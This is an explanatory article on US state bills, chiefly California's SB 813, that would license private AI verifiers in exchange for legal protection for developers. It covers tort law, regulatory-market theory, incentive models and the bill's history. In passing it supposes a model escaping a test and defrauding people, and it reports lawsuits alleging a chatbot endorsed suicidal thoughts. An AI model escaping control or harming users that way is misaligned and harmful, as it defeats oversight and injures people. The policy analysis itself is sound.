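# State proposals for private verification of AI developers in exchange for legal protection

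## What the proposals would trade, and the injury law they would change

Since 2025, lawmakers in several US states have considered letting private organizations assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems or their developers. These organizations, which the state would designate or license, are usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers would choose whether to take part, and those that passed would get some protection when people sued them over harm from their products. This protection is called a safe harbor, a rule that reduces or removes legal liability for those who meet stated conditions.

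Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, has promoted the idea in California and elsewhere. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman explained the exchange in October 2025 for Axios' *Bill spotlight*. A company would ask an IVO to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care in an area of risk, such as children's safety, and would gain protection from certain levels of legal risk. Freedman granted that some danger would remain, but he expected "a system of less risk than the industry standard."

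California has since enacted the checks without the safe harbor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The signed text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how it will designate IVOs. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action," and the developer gets no further protection. The bill started in March 2025 with near-total immunity for certified systems, but successive drafts first weakened that protection and then dropped it (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), so accounts of SB 813 from different dates may describe different protections.

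Other states can still adopt the full trade of legal protection for private verification, and California could return to it. How much developers would gain and injured people would lose depends on what injured people can do under current law.

### How an injured person can sue today

In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee tested the bill's March 26, 2025 version with a hypothetical case. A developer makes an AI application that drives vehicles, and a state-approved private body certifies it. A company buys the application for its fleet, notices serious safety problems with it, and sends the vehicles onto public streets anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The committee concluded that the pedestrian's family could have held neither the developer nor the fleet company liable under that version, because the certificate protected both from liability for anything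 short of intentional misconduct.

Without such a bill, the family can sue both companies. Injury law in the United States is mostly state law, and the rules vary somewhat. SB 813 would have changed California's. The most familiar claim is negligence. Section 1714(a) of the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care or skill in managing their property or person. The claim has four elements: the defendant owed a duty to use care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused the injury, and the plaintiff suffered damage. The family must prove each element by a "preponderance of the evidence," which the California law firm Shouse Law explains as more likely true than not. The claim therefore fails if the evidence on any element is evenly balanced.

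Under the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), jurors decide only whether the defendant was negligent, whether the plaintiff was harmed, and whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty. Duty is often not the difficult issue in California, because section 1714 imposes a general duty and courts make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. The legislature has more freedom to create exceptions by statute, and a full safe harbor would be one.

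A jury usually decides whether a company breached its duty of care. The law expects the level of caution that a reasonably prudent person would use in like circumstances, known as the standard of care. Under the Judicial Council of California's more specific instruction for companies that make products, *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, jurors balance what the company knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of taking safety measures. "Should have known" includes a duty to inspect and test, so a developer can't avoid liability by not looking for risks.

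Under these rules, the fleet company has a weak defense, because it knew about the problems and could have kept the vehicles in the garage. The case against the developer is harder, because the family has to show what the developer knew or could have found out and what a fix would have cost, and most of that evidence is in the developer's own files. The federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) says that people harmed by an AI system may struggle to prove that the system was the cause, or even to recognize it. It adds that information from audits and disclosures could help them decide whether to sue, and could also help companies defend themselves. An audit report is therefore potential evidence for either side, even without a safe harbor.

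Under the second main claim, strict products liability, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product whether or not it was careless. California's leading case on defective designs began at a building site in Santa Cruz in August 1970. Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader when his coworkers saw the load begin to tip and shouted to him to jump. He jumped, and a piece of falling lumber hit him. Barker's experts testified that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers, the arms that steady a crane. The jury found for the defendants, ten to two.

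The state's Supreme Court reversed that judgment because the trial judge had told jurors to ask whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use," which required the plaintiff to prove too much. Writing for the court in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, Tobriner (1978) set out two ways to prove that a design is defective. The plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, as long as the accident happened during a use that the manufacturer intended or could reasonably have foreseen. Or the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors may weigh how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what costs and drawbacks it would have had. Tobriner put the burden of proof on the manufacturer because it understands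 these technical matters and the injured person usually does not.

The pedestrian's family could bring a strict liability claim even though the pedestrian never bought or used the product. Peters (1969) dealt with an injured bystander in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp*, and Justia's text of *Shepard v. Superior Court*, a later California decision, says that strict liability covers bystanders because injury to them is a foreseeable risk of the manufacturer's business. The family could therefore require the developer to justify the design of its driving application. Proof that the developer took reasonable precautions would be no defense, since the jury judges the product with hindsight. A certificate that the developer exercised care is thus relevant to a negligence claim but, unless a statute gives it some further effect, is no defense to a claim that the product itself was defective.

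The fleet company probably faces only the negligence claim. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a plaintiff who relies on consumer expectations must show that the defendant manufactured, distributed or sold the product. A company that only runs the vehicles does none of these.

### Whether an AI system is a product

Strict liability applies to products, and courts have not settled whether AI software counts as one. A vehicle clearly does, but an application that a developer sells separately to a fleet owner is less certain, and a chatbot is even less certain.

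The best-known ruling comes from a federal court in Florida, where a mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that products liability law did not apply because its chatbot was software. On May 21, 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats this as a turning point, as its title suggests. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* is more cautious. It says that the claims went forward, that whether the chatbot was a product remained open, and that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. The cautious reading seems better, because letting a claim proceed does not decide whether the plaintiff should win.

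In a California trial over social media, by contrast, the court was unwilling to apply products liability to the platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The plaintiffs still won, because the jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The result shows why lawyers plead both theories. Kristie Carrier's complaint against OpenAI over the death of Alice Carrier, published in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. It adds claims for unfair business practices, for wrongful death (the survivors' own loss) and for survival (the claims that the dead person could have brought). The pedestrian's family would plead much the same list, except perhaps for the unfair-practices claim.

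More such cases are pending. On February 3, 2026, an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026) put lawsuits against OpenAI from several California courts under common management. The National Law Review counts twelve. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. If courts decide that these systems are products, developers will face more liability, and a safe harbor will be more valuable to them.

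California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code still allows other defenses, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The developer of the driving application could not blame the application, but it could still argue that the pedestrian died because the fleet company ignored a danger it had seen.

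### What the checkers would do

People in this debate use "evaluate," "audit," "verify" and "certify" almost interchangeably, although the differences matter a great deal to a court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups the first three, along with "assess," under third-party assessment.

An evaluation is a test or measurement. Engineers might run the driving application through simulated street crossings and count how often it fails to stop. An audit is a structured examination of a system or company against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. The auditor may use evaluations but will also read records and look at how the company handles the faults it finds. Software audits predate modern AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), describes one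 from the 1980s that found American Airlines' booking program put the airline's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. Verification is narrower than an audit and means confirming a particular claim, for instance that the developer retests the application after every update.

None of these activities changes anyone's legal position by itself. Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that a system or company meets a standard, and a legislature can attach a legal consequence to it. In the March 2025 version of SB 813, the certificate triggered the immunity. The law that Newsom signed has no certificates. Under that law, an IVO is an AI auditor that the state has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, and a "covered AI audit" examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.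 A companion statute, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. In the pedestrian's case, the signed law could produce an audit report on the developer's controls, but even an accurate report might give the jury little evidence of why the vehicle failed to stop.

Licensing goes further than certification, because a company without a license may not operate. California already licenses driverless cars. In October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, according to an analysis from the California Assembly. Under an opt-in certification scheme, a developer that loses its certificate can keep selling its products,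 though it loses its legal protection and perhaps some customers.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already have to publish some claims that an outsider could verify. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for handling serious risks, and New York has passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act. Both laws rely mainly on companies' own statements about themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2026 that California had not yet required independent AI audits, and SB 813 later left them voluntary.

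### The other "safe harbor"

The same phrase also names a different proposal, which would protect outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) argues for it and reports that, in a review of seven major developers' policies, none offered comprehensive protection for independent testing. Companies' terms of service often forbid the adversarial probing that this testing requires, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban from the platform or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

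In the state bills on private verification, "safe harbor" means legal protection for developers, which limits what people harmed by an AI product, or their families, can do to its developer. The term can also refer to protection for researchers, which limits what a developer can do to people who test its product. A legislature could adopt either without the other. When NTIA asked for public comment on AI accountability, few respondents raised either idea. Of those who did, a number favored protecting researchers and perhaps some auditors, while some doubted that AI companies should have a safe harbor for harm their systems cause.

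## The theory of licensed private regulators

The state bills draw on the idea of a regulatory market, in which licensed private regulators compete for clients while the government sets and enforces the outcomes they must achieve. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed such a market for AI. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, had already developed the general model in a book. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, a frontier developer that such a system would regulate. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives a fuller version of the proposal.

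### How a regulatory market works

The government first sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. It then licenses several private regulators, for-profit or nonprofit, after each has shown that its methods can achieve the outcome. Every company in the field has to buy the services of one of them, but it can choose which one and can switch later. Companies compare the regulators on cost and efficiency. In theory they can't choose a regulator for its leniency, because one that falls short of the government's outcome risks losing its license.

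A private regulator gets its authority from its contract with the company and from the government, which lets it impose requirements and collect fines. It could write rules and inspect for compliance, as an agency does, but Hadfield and Clark hope it would also invent new methods. In one of their examples, a regulator of self-driving cars requires companies to share data from their vehicles and uses machine learning to spot driving that raises the risk of an accident. The government tracks accidents and checks whether one regulator's clients are causing too many. If so, it can attach conditions to that regulator's license, suspend it or revoke it.

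Detailed government rules specify much more. Under Canada's toy safety rules, a plush toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimeters in seven seconds or less. Officials can write such a rule because they know how toys burn. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments don't yet know how to write the equivalent for AI, a gap they call the technical deficit.

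Under pure self-regulation, the industry chooses both the goals and the methods. Hadfield and Clark call the result a democratic deficit. Their main example is the International Organization for Standardization, whose committees consist mostly of industry experts. Under its standard for managing AI systems, a company sets its own objectives, such as fairness, and then documents how it pursues them. The public can't read such standards without paying. Hadfield and Clark bought fourteen for about $2,500, on condition that they not share copies. They don't object to engineers deciding how to keep a steam boiler from exploding, since everyone shares that goal. But people disagree about what counts as fair treatment by a hiring system. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to settle that question and private regulators to work out how to achieve the goal.

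A private regulator could also hold licenses from several governments, so that a company could meet all their different requirements through one regulator. This is attractive in the United States, where developers complain about the prospect of fifty sets of state rules.

### Whether the premises hold

The argument assumes that governments lack the expertise and speed to write good rules for AI but can specify and measure the outcomes they want. It also assumes that competition will improve the private regulators' methods, and that the threat of losing a license will stop that competition from lowering standards.

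There is decent evidence for the first premise. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points to the federal Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The bureau has outdated computer systems and too little money, even though both parties have often supported the controls. But Ball grants that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable people. China has also produced precise rules fairly quickly. A standard that implements its 2023 measures on generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark, who describe the standard, say its effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown.

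Governments would still need their own technical expertise under a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark accept that they would have to hire technical staff to oversee the private regulators. An agency that can't assess an AI system will also find it hard to judge whether a private regulator has assessed it well.

The second premise is the most important, and whether it holds depends on the harm. Car crashes are frequent, and governments already count them. Some harms from chatbots may also be common enough to count, although it is often hard to establish that the chatbot was the cause. Catastrophes are much rarer. Hadfield and Clark consider a frontier model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would license companies that specialize in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and each developer would have to hire one. To get a license, a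 red-teaming company would have to satisfy a group of experts that its work "warrants high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists in this way. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and they would judge the quality of the testing because there would be no attacks to count. That may be the best anyone can do, but it means the government can't check private regulators against measured outcomes, which was supposed to keep them honest.

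A government could learn little about its regulators by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year under a lax regulator and a 0.1 percent chance under a strict one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 95 percent under the lax regulator and 99.5 percent under the strict one. Five such years would give the government almost no evidence about which regulator was better, even though one allowed ten times the risk.

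The government could instead measure something more frequent, such as security breaches or failed tests. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually set targets for the number of incidents that cause injury or property damage. These indicators help measure catastrophic risk only if they rise and fall with it, which is hard to check without catastrophes. Tests of AI systems also have weaknesses. And because there are few frontier developers, each private regulator might have only one or two clients, which would make it hard for the government to tell whether a good record was due to the regulator or the client.

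The small number of developers is a problem for the third premise too. Hadfield and Clark say that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, it will be hard to sustain several regulators that each have several clients and fear losing them. Their remedies, such as limits on market share, can't create more developers. And competition improves only what customers care about. A cheaper method that catches just as many faults benefits everyone, but a regulator's clients may be equally pleased with one that catches fewer. The third premise therefore depends on the second, because a government that can't measure the outcome won't notice the difference.

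The fourth premise requires a government to be able to find failures and willing to punish them. Hadfield and Clark say that their model cannot supply this political will. Experience with similar arrangements is mixed. Clark and Hadfield treat the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings, but they draw more hopeful lessons from private certifiers of medical devices and from the approved regulators of legal services in the United Kingdom.

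### A game between regulators and companies

A government that can detect failures still has to decide how to reward private regulators. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied this decision using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have earned others high payoffs. Their model has 50 private regulators, 50 AI companies, and a government outside the game that sets the payments.

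Each regulator first chooses its quality. A high-quality regulator invests in staff and tools, so it earns 1 unit less profit than a low-quality one. In the main example, a high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a low-quality one never does. Companies see which kind of regulator they face and then follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality regulator.

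The companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. In the main example, a company that skips safety work is 1.5 times as fast but runs a 60 percent risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The prize is worth 100 per round and safety work costs 1. If no one can catch unsafe companies, two companies do better when both are safe (49 each, on average) than when both are unsafe (30 each). But a safe company that races an unsafe one loses and still pays for its safety work, which leaves it with −1, so companies learn to be unsafe.

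With a high-quality regulator, being safe becomes the better strategy. The regulator slows the unsafe companies it catches to half the speed of a safe one, so a safe company's expected payoff against an unsafe rival is now 39.

Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for conditions in which companies would collectively gain from being safe but choose not to be. If *p* is the chance of avoiding disaster and *s* is the speed advantage, the zone is roughly where *p* lies between 1/(3*s*) and 1/*s*. (The paper prints both inequalities the wrong way round.) With a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone covers disaster risks between about 33 and 78 percent.

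The government can't see directly which regulators are high-quality, so it has to pay for something it can observe. A bounty incentive pays a regulator for catching unsafe companies. A vigilant incentive pays it for every company it oversees but takes the money back if the government discovers that it missed an unsafe one. With a payment of 1.2, the paper's formulas give regulators these profits:

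| What companies do | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Most of the result comes from the bottom row, where companies are safe only under a high-quality regulator. That regulator has no one to catch, so a bounty earns it nothing and it loses what it invested. With a vigilant incentive, the high-quality regulator keeps its payment and the low-quality one loses it, which makes high quality slightly more profitable. The bounty in this example is too small to cover the cost of high quality even when every company is unsafe. A bounty above about 1.67 would cover it in that case, but wouldn't help in the bottom row.

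The vigilant payment must exceed (*r*<sub>L</sub> − *r*<sub>H</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>L</sub>²), where *r*<sub>L</sub> and *r*<sub>H</sub> are the profits of low- and high-quality regulators before any payment and *p*<sub>L</sub> is the low-quality regulator's detection rate. Here the threshold is 1. If low-quality regulators caught half of the unsafe companies, it would rise to 1.33, because they would keep their payments more often.

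In the simulations, bounties had almost no effect in the dilemma zone, where regulators stayed low-quality and companies stayed unsafe. Vigilant incentives led many regulators to invest and reduced unsafe behavior but did not eliminate it. As the top row shows, once companies are always safe, a regulator earns more by cutting its quality, and unsafe behavior can then return.

Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a single government regulator that has the same 60 percent detection rate. The government regulator did better inside the dilemma zone, where it deterred all unsafe behavior. Outside the zone, it kept punishing companies for risks that the model counts as worth taking, while most private regulators stopped investing. Bova and colleagues conclude that a regulatory market works better than a single government regulator when the government doesn't know how large the risks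 are.

This conclusion depends on how Bova and colleagues measure welfare. In their basic model, social welfare is the sum of the companies' payoffs, excluding harm to anyone else. If skipping safety work makes companies four times as fast, taking the risk gives higher welfare in the model even when the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Bova and colleagues use similar numbers to illustrate large language models, and conclude that a regulatory market there would mainly bring overregulation. Regulatory markets look much better when they add harm to outsiders that is, for example, 20 percent as large as society's benefit from having the technology early. They say that overregulation stops being an important concern once such harm is large enough. But avoiding overregulation was the main advantage of a regulatory market over a government regulator, so that advantage shrinks too.

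The model also leaves out much of what worries critics of private verification. It assumes that regulators and companies can't collude, and it assigns each company a regulator, so no company can look for a lenient one. It also assumes that the government can force every company to take part and can discover which failures a regulator missed. The paper acknowledges that discovering those failures requires the government to monitor AI companies itself. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), a revised version that calls the bounties "adversarial incentives," adds that the benefits weaken when there are only about 10 AI companies. *Trust AI Regulation* (2024) models the users of AI systems, whom Bova et al. leave out, and also finds that regulators' incentives matter.

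A state that licenses IVOs can create a kind of vigilant incentive by revoking an IVO's license, and with it the IVO's fees, when it finds that the IVO missed something. The threat of revocation has little effect if the state never checks the IVO's work.

### An opt-in version for frontier developers

Dean Ball adapted the theory in April 2025 while he was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promoted the California bill, although his paper gives only his own views. Fathom has since turned his version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

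In Ball's plan, the legislature creates a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry. A frontier developer can opt in to one of these bodies. The body publishes safety and security standards, certifies that the developer meets them, and audits it once a year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbor from tort liability (liability for wrongful injury) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body finds that it no longer complies. The commission audits and re-licenses the private bodies periodically, and can revoke the license of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring a developer's violations.

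In a state, the attorney general and the heads of public research universities might sit on the commission alongside appointees of the governor and legislature. The commission would have no broad power to write rules. Ball suggests that lawmakers could keep the private bodies independent by requiring the bodies' staff to sell any shares in AI companies, capping the proportion of staff with industry experience, and barring people who recently worked for frontier developers from the bodies' boards.

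When the commission revokes a body's license, every developer that the body certified loses its safe harbor. If a lax body certified Companies A and B, and it loses its license after Company B's model causes a major harm, Company A loses its protection too. Ball intends this to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient body, and calls it a blunt instrument. The commission could be reluctant to revoke a license, because doing so would strip protection from developers that had done nothing wrong. Ball doesn't say whether developers would also lose protection for harm that had already occurred. If they didn't, people injured by Company B's model might still be unable to sue, even though their injuries had exposed the body's laxity.

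This safe harbor is much narrower than the one in the March 2025 version of SB 813, which covered everything short of intentional misconduct. Developers would still be liable for workplace injuries and for what their models do while the company itself is running them. For example, if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, its developer could be sued. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes would also survive. Ball's plan excludes self-driving cars and robots, so it wouldn't affect the family of the pedestrian in the California committee's example.

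The effect on lawsuits over chatbots and suicide is less clear. A developer could argue that the user had misused the chatbot, while the family would say that it was defective in ordinary use.

Ball also offers weaker forms of protection. The safe harbor could cover only harm below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer could have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would have to accept that the developer was careful unless the plaintiff produced enough evidence to the contrary. Lawmakers could instead use a rebuttable presumption for every claim, though Ball expects some developers would then decline to take part.

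### The case against leaving standards to lawsuits

Ball thinks tort law handles most accidents reasonably well, including many that will involve AI, but he objects to making developers liable for what their customers do. A person who loses money in a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and no one sues the power company because a criminal used electricity. He argues that AI will be a similarly basic technology, with even more uses. Liability for negligence depends on whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and he doubts that any misuse of AI would count as unforeseeable, since intelligence is involved in everything people do. He imagines someone who sells water from a spring that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything anyone does with it.

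His other objections are more practical. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards for AI, in whatever order cases reached them, and one bad ruling could set the industry back. Plaintiffs would sue the richest company instead of the most culpable one, so if a small startup's AI agent caused harm, they might sue the large developer whose model it used. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could almost always have been more careful by keeping the model closed, so a negligence rule might in practice make them liable however careful they were otherwise. Lawsuits are also expensive. Ball says only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with about 85 percent under the federal compensation program for vaccine injuries.

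Ball cites Gabriel Weil, Bryan Choi and Catherine Sharkey among the scholars who would use liability to make developers more careful. Defenders of that approach can reasonably reply that developers would not be liable for every harm, because negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care. A developer that took sensible precautions against a foreseeable fraud should win even if the fraud succeeded.

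The comparison with phone and power companies is weaker than it looks. AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, and many can monitor how people use them. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards he wants. He also points out that many industries with these protections are among the most heavily regulated in the country. That regulation is mandatory, whereas his plan would be voluntary.

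The figures on compensation don't support a safe harbor either. The vaccine program delivers more of its money to victims because it pays them without a lawsuit. Ball's plan has no compensation fund, so someone whose claim the safe harbor blocked would get nothing from the developer. The figures would better support adding a fund.

Ball's worry about uncertainty is more persuasive. Most tort cases end in settlement or dismissal, so courts may take years to say what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Tort law also deals poorly with the worst disasters, because a company can't pay damages greater than its assets. AI Frontiers proposes a different remedy, which is to make developers carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money, while an IVO might lose only a client or a license. But insurers would have as much trouble as governments in estimating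 the risk of events that have never happened. Ball also describes how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day care providers and many others unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all.

### Why voluntary schemes need a safe harbor

Hadfield and Clark's model requires a company to choose a private regulator, while Ball's plan and most of the state bills make this optional. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the House in July 2026, is closer to the original theory because, according to AI Frontiers, it would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs. Clark and Hadfield did suggest in 2020 that a regulatory market could begin with voluntary efforts by industry, but only as a first step toward government oversight.

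If participation is compulsory, a legislature doesn't need to offer companies protection from lawsuits, though it still could. A voluntary system has to give companies a reason to join, and the state bills have mostly offered legal protection. Much of the burden of making the system voluntary therefore falls on injured people, whose claims this protection weakens.

This also limits how strict a voluntary system can be. A developer will join if it expects to gain more from legal protection and a better reputation than it spends on verification and meeting the standard. If the standard becomes stricter, some developers will leave. The state can keep them by offering more protection, but then injured people lose more. SB 813, as Newsom signed it in September 2026, has no safe harbor, so a developer's main reasons to hire an IVO in California are its reputation and the chance that a good audit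 will help it in court.

The developers that most need checking may not join. Verification is easiest for a company that already meets the standard, while a careless company that would have to change a great deal can stay out. That company remains subject to ordinary injury law, but no IVO will check its systems before someone gets hurt. The deterrent effect that Bova and colleagues found depends on unsafe companies having to face a regulator.

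Losing a license or certificate also matters less in a voluntary system, because the company returns to the legal position it had before it joined. In a compulsory system, a company whose regulator loses its license has to find another regulator to stay in business.

Ball argues that letting developers choose between private governance and ordinary tort law is an advantage, because their choices will be a market test of which works better. Those choices alone would show which system developers prefer, but not why. Developers might prefer private governance because it prevents harm at lower cost, or because it leaves more of the cost with the people who are harmed.

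## California's SB 813, from its first text to the law signed in 2026

Sen. Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill requiring occupational therapists to keep patients' records for ten years instead of seven. On March 26 he replaced that text with a plan for private AI regulators, as California legislators often do with existing bills after the deadline for introducing new ones. Over the next seventeen months, before sending the bill to the governor, legislators changed almost everything about the plan but still had private bodies do the checking.

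| Version | Who approves verifiers | What an applicant submits | What a verifier does | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A plan that the Attorney General cannot modify | Certifies that developers take heightened care | After three years, or sooner if the Attorney General revokes it |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | A plan that meets the Attorney General's minimum requirements | Certifies specific models and applications | After three years unless renewed |
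| January 2026 | A new standards commission | A plan for reducing AI risks | Carries out its plan and reports each year | No rule in the bill's official digest |
| June and July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a commission's criteria | Left open | Assesses whether systems go well beyond legal requirements | Under procedures that the commission writes |
| Signed law | Government Operations Agency | Qualifications, proposed methods and supporting documents | Assesses risks and audits internal controls | Under procedures that the agency writes, with no fixed term |

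### Private regulators under the Attorney General

Under the March 26, 2025 text in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025), the state Attorney General would have designated one or more "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), the 2025 versions' term for IVOs. Each applicant had to submit a plan with ten elements, including its methods for auditing AI systems, its approach to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a way for developers to report incidents to it. The applicant also had to propose how long its certificates would last and how large a model update could be before the developer needed a new certificate.

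The bill set no technical standard for AI systems. Each MRO would write its own, and the Attorney General would decide whether the MRO's plan as a whole ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" but could not modify the plan. This left the methods to private regulators, as the theory of regulatory markets recommends, but a government cannot check whether risk is "acceptable" until someone decides how much is acceptable.

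The Attorney General could presumably reject a weak plan, but had to designate at least one MRO. A coalition of consumer and child advocacy groups complained that this duty seemed to apply even if no applicant met the minimum requirements. The California Senate Judiciary Committee printed the coalition's letter in its analysis of the bill and raised several problems of its own.

The bill let an applicant tailor its plan to one part of the AI market but didn't confine its certificates to that part. An MRO that knew only about chatbots could have certified the driving application in the committee's example of the pedestrian. The committee also couldn't tell whether MROs would certify companies or products, because they were to certify that developers took heightened care under one clause but decertify models and applications that fell short under another.

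A designation lasted three years, after which the MRO could apply again. The Attorney General could revoke it sooner on any of five grounds:

- the MRO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- the MRO systematically failed to follow its plan
- a material change compromised its independence from the AI industry
- new technology had made its methods obsolete
- a system that it had certified caused a significant harm

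The last of these could have been strict, since one accident might have been enough. But the coalition objected to the qualifying words, under which an MRO that occasionally departed from its plan, or certified products that caused many smaller harms, might have kept its designation. The committee was more concerned about how the Attorney General would find out. The bill relied on an annual report from each MRO and an annual audit that each MRO would conduct of its own board, funding and resources.

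### Why industry and consumer groups both opposed the bill

Fathom sponsored the bill. In the California legislature, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps write it, while the author is the legislator who carries it. Fathom told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to become MROs. It might therefore have stood to benefit from the bill.

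Fathom and 21 individuals were the only registered supporters at the April 2025 hearing. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI was changing too quickly for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could write strong standards while still answering to the government. Seven organizations opposed the bill, some representing technology companies and other businesses, and others representing consumers, children or lawyers who sue companies on behalf of injured people.

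The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office was the wrong body to approve MROs, because the job required technical expertise. It also wanted objective criteria in place of phrases such as "heightened care" and "significant harm," and objected that the bill kept industry out of the MROs. TechNet, a technology trade association, shared that last concern and wanted California to build on established standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, instead of creating new ones.

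Trade groups opposed the bill even though it offered certified developers near-total immunity. That immunity depended on standards that outsiders would write, so a developer that found those standards unworkable would have had to go without protection while its competitors had it. The trade groups don't make this argument in their letters, but it would explain why they focused on who would write the standards.

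Consumer groups objected most strongly to the immunity. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that judges and juries could already take good standards into account, and that injured people shouldn't lose their rights if an MRO's standards proved bad. A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy also objected to handing a public responsibility to private bodies with such vague instructions. It doubted that any organization in the country, except perhaps Fathom, could meet the bill's requirements for MROs. It preferred to make AI developers accept regulation, as makers of other dangerous products must.

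Industry and the coalition both thought the bill was vague. Industry wanted more influence over the standards, while the coalition wanted the legislature to give the Attorney General clearer instructions and more power, and to remove the immunity.

### The first rewrite

McNerney agreed to amendments at the April 29 hearing, and the committee approved the bill 10–0 on that condition. Under the amended version of May 1, 2025, MROs would certify specific models and applications, not companies. The Attorney General would write regulations setting conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for MROs' plans, and could charge MROs fees to cover the state's costs. The amendments also replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

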